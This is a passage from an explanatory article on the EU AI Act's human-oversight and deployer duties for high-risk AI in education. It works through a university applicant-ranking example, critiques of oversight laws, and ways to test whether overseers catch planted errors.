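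The requirement on awareness of automation bias is the weakest, because a person can know about the bias and still have it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can display a warning beside every mark, for example, but it cannot stop a school from giving one teacher 300 marks to check in one night. They also expect the awareness requirement to be difficult to enforce.

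### Whether approving every output is enough

Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring a person on the loop. On this reading, approving each output is not in itself oversight, so a school could require a teacher to approve every mark and still fail to comply if nobody has the preparation and power to notice that the system is going wrong.

They contrast Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires oversight to be effective, with Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22's wording concerns whether a person took part in the decision, so a perfunctory approval might satisfy it. The data protection authorities' guidance narrows the difference, because it also requires more than a token approval.

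Article 14 also supports a different reading, in which the person who makes the decision can be the overseer. The article never mentions loops, and its passage on automation bias refers to recommendations for decisions "to be taken by natural persons". Someone who makes the final decision can disregard a recommendation, as the article requires overseers to be able to do. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 even requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

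Baum and Laux could reply that the article introduces this confirmation with the words "in addition", which suggests that ordinary oversight is something else. They also allow one person to hold both roles, and they say they aim to provide useful categories, not to interpret the Act's own terms. The two readings differ less in practice than they seem to, because under either one, a teacher who approves each mark can be an overseer if she can also recognise a recurring fault and stop the system. Her approvals do not prove that she can do this.

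### What the school has to do

Much of the work falls on the deployer, normally the school or university. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires it to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not define support, but a teacher without time to read the essays probably lacks it.

The deployer must also:

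- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk of the kind the Act covers, and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them;
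- tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

A public authority must also register its use of the system, and may not use one that is missing from the EU's database. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess the system's likely effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it, and describe how human oversight will work.

Article 26 lets a school decide how to organise its staff. The school could appoint one full-time overseer or divide the job among several teachers, as long as they can do what the provider's oversight measures require.

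### Which uses in education are high-risk

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists them by purpose, and its third point covers education. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the text. The list has four uses, at every level from primary school to vocational training:

| High-risk use | Example |
|---|---|
| Deciding on access or admission, or assigning people to institutions | Ranking university applicants |
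| Evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer a student's learning | Scoring exam essays |
| Assessing what level of education someone should receive or can access | Recommending the academic or vocational track |
| Monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests | Flagging suspected cheating on a webcam |

Texas's essay-scoring engine would be on this list if Texas were in the EU. An AI tutor that chooses each exercise from a student's earlier results would probably be on it too, although the European grid for teachers treats a single choice of exercise as low in severity. A dropout score like Wisconsin's is harder to classify, because it predicts graduation but does not itself decide what a student may study. The education uses on the list do not include gun detection or following up absences. Software that screens job applicants for a school falls under a separate employment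 category. The Act bans the use of AI to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, for example because it does not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. Under the Act, a system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for departures from earlier decision patterns, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The Act's preamble gives a school example of the third, software that checks afterwards whether a teacher's grades depart from her usual pattern. Such software must not replace or influence her completed assessment without proper human review.

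The exception never applies to systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate things such as a person's ability or behaviour. It therefore does not cover most software that ranks applicants. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasons and register the system.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on education and some principles for every area listed in Annex III. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, one of these principles is that human involvement, such as having a person make the final decision, has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. Human involvement is part of complying with the rules for high-risk systems.

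### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU technology law. The final version, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), came into force on 27 July, less than a week before the old deadline. The reasons given in its preamble are that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

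| Date | What applies to schools |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | GDPR, including Article 22 |
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first bans and its duty on staff's AI literacy |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including Articles 14 and 26 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the December 2027 date. The omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but softened the general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

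If a provider puts a system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The same exemption covers later copies of the same type and model. A provider could sell one copy of an admissions system in November 2027 and another to a private university in 2029, and neither buyer would have to meet Article 26 while the design stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

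Enforcement will also vary, because each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies. A state school might therefore not be fined for a breach that would get a private school fined.

### A university that ranks its applicants

Suppose a public university receives 6,000 applications for 600 places. Reading each one takes 12 minutes, or 1,200 hours in total. It buys a system that scores every application and ranks the applicants, which is a high-risk use. The Act does not prescribe particular designs, but the provider and the university could meet the requirements like this:

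| The overseer must be able to | The provider builds | The university arranges |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Accuracy figures for each type of school certificate, and a running comparison of scores by group | Training on those figures, and a named person who checks the comparison every week |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A setting that hides the score until the reader has recorded her own view | A rule that the setting stays on, and a daily limit on applications per reader |
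| Interpret the output | A display of the grades and documents behind each score | Practice on last year's applications |
| Override it | A control that moves an applicant up or down | Authority for readers to use it without asking the committee |
| Stop it | A halt that keeps every application and removes the ranking | Someone who may order the halt, and enough readers to finish by hand |

The stop button in the last row is practical only if the university has staff to take over. If it stops the system with 3,000 applications left, its staff need 600 hours to read them. A university that has already moved its readers to other jobs cannot realistically stop the system, even if the button works.

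The university must also comply with the GDPR. If staff read the top 900 applications in full and reject the other 5,100 because of their rank, nobody has considered those 5,100 applicants individually, even if an overseer watches the averages and can halt the system. Their rejections look like decisions based solely on automated processing. Consent is a doubtful exception if applicants have no other way to apply, and the university would struggle to show that automation is necessary when it used to read every application. Unless national law authorises the arrangement, the university needs a person to decide each rejection.

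Spending three minutes on each of the 5,100 would take 255 hours. Adding the 180 hours for the top 900 brings the total to 435, little more than a third of the original 1,200. In three minutes, a reader can compare the score with the applicant's grades and catch an obvious mistake, but can't weigh two similar applicants against each other. The university would then have people in the loop for individual decisions and on the loop for the system as a whole.

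### Monitoring, deciding and intervening

The Act lists what overseers must be able to do but says little about how they should work together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that partly fills this gap. In it, overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, then monitor the effects. The framework divides this work into at least three layers. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs, those in the systemic layer look for patterns and change the system, and those in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties.

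An error in the university's system shows why it needs all three. In Germany, the average on the school-leaving certificate runs from 1.0, the best, to 4.0, the lowest pass. If the system treated higher numbers as better, it would rank an outstanding applicant with a 1.2 near the bottom.

A reader can catch this error only if the certificate is on her screen, she notices the mismatch in her three minutes, and she knows that 1.2 is excellent. Gaube and colleagues call these conditions information availability, detection and interpretation. A reader who has never seen a German certificate may look at the error and approve it.

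If she recognises it, she moves the applicant up. That corrects only one of perhaps 240 cases, so she also reports the problem to the person who monitors the whole system. The monitor finds only two applicants with German certificates in the top 900, when there would be about 36 if they were typical of all applicants. The monitor has the university stop using the rankings for applicants with German certificates and asks the provider for a correction. A compliance officer then decides whether the university must notify the national authority, and has staff reconsider any of these applicants they have already rejected.

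To intervene, overseers also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action has to be feasible at that moment. The university can rerank the applicants in May, but by October, when the term has started and the places are full, it may only be able to apologize.

The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar, and Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template for describing who oversees what. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two people shared the oversight and each might leave a problem to the other. The trials suggest that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but they did not test whether overseers who used it caught more errors.

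### The objection that people cannot do the job

In 2022, Ben Green made the best-known case against laws that require human oversight. He reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. In his own experiments with risk scores, people judged an algorithm's accuracy poorly. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. He would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses an algorithm, and to submit its reasons to public review.

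In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related danger, which she calls the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failure takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. If a newspaper found out about the rejected German applicants, the university could blame the reader who had spent three minutes on each file.

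In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, economic researcher Johannes Walter says too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once someone is checking it.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. Allegheny County's call workers, for example, often overruled wrong scores because they had information of their own. This is an argument for laws that require training, information and authority, as the AI Act does, over laws that require only a person's presence. It does not show that the Act's conditions are sufficient, and nobody can observe their effect on schools until they apply.

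The Act also gives oversight a more modest role than Green's criticism might suggest. Providers have separate duties on data quality, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 particularly covers the risks that remain after those duties are met. If nobody can oversee a high-risk system effectively, the provider has not met Article 14 and should not sell the system for that use. This is close to what Green wants, provided that authorities demand evidence that oversight works and do not just accept a provider's description of its stop button.

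The duties in Articles 14 and 26 fall on the provider and the institution, not on the individual overseer. If a university gives a reader three minutes, no training in foreign certificates and no power to change a rank, those conditions would be evidence of the university's own breach. That may help her if the authority investigates, but nothing in either article stops the university from disciplining her first. A record of her training, her workload and the problems she reported would give her some protection.

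### How an authority could test compliance

The simplest test is a checklist an inspector can use to confirm that the university has named its overseers, trained them and given them an override button. This costs little and would catch the worst cases, but a university could pass even if its overseers miss most errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that the legal criteria are hard to turn into measurements and that standard evaluation methods may not be enough. Baum and Laux add that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

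A better test is to plant known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for people who oversee AI agents. For example, a tester could give each reader 400 of last year's applications with their rankings, after deliberately making 40 of the rankings wrong.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rankings corrected, out of 40 | 30 | 12 |
| Correct rankings made wrong, out of 360 | 36 | 4 |
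| Wrong rankings at the end | 46 | 32 |

Reader A catches far more of the errors, and a test that counted only those would rate her as the better overseer. But she also spoils 36 correct rankings, so the university would have done better to leave the system alone. Gaube and colleagues likewise say that the most demanding kind of oversight reduces both the AI's mistakes and those that people introduce. The totals count every mistake equally, though some may be more serious than others. If Reader A's mistakes only send weak applicants to a second reading, while the errors she catches would have denied strong applicants their places, the university might still prefer her.

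The provider could run such a test before selling the system, but the results would not apply to a university that gives readers half as much time. The university would have to repeat the test with its own staff at their normal pace. Forty planted errors per reader are also too few to detect small differences, so an authority would do better to judge the whole team's results than to pass or fail individuals.
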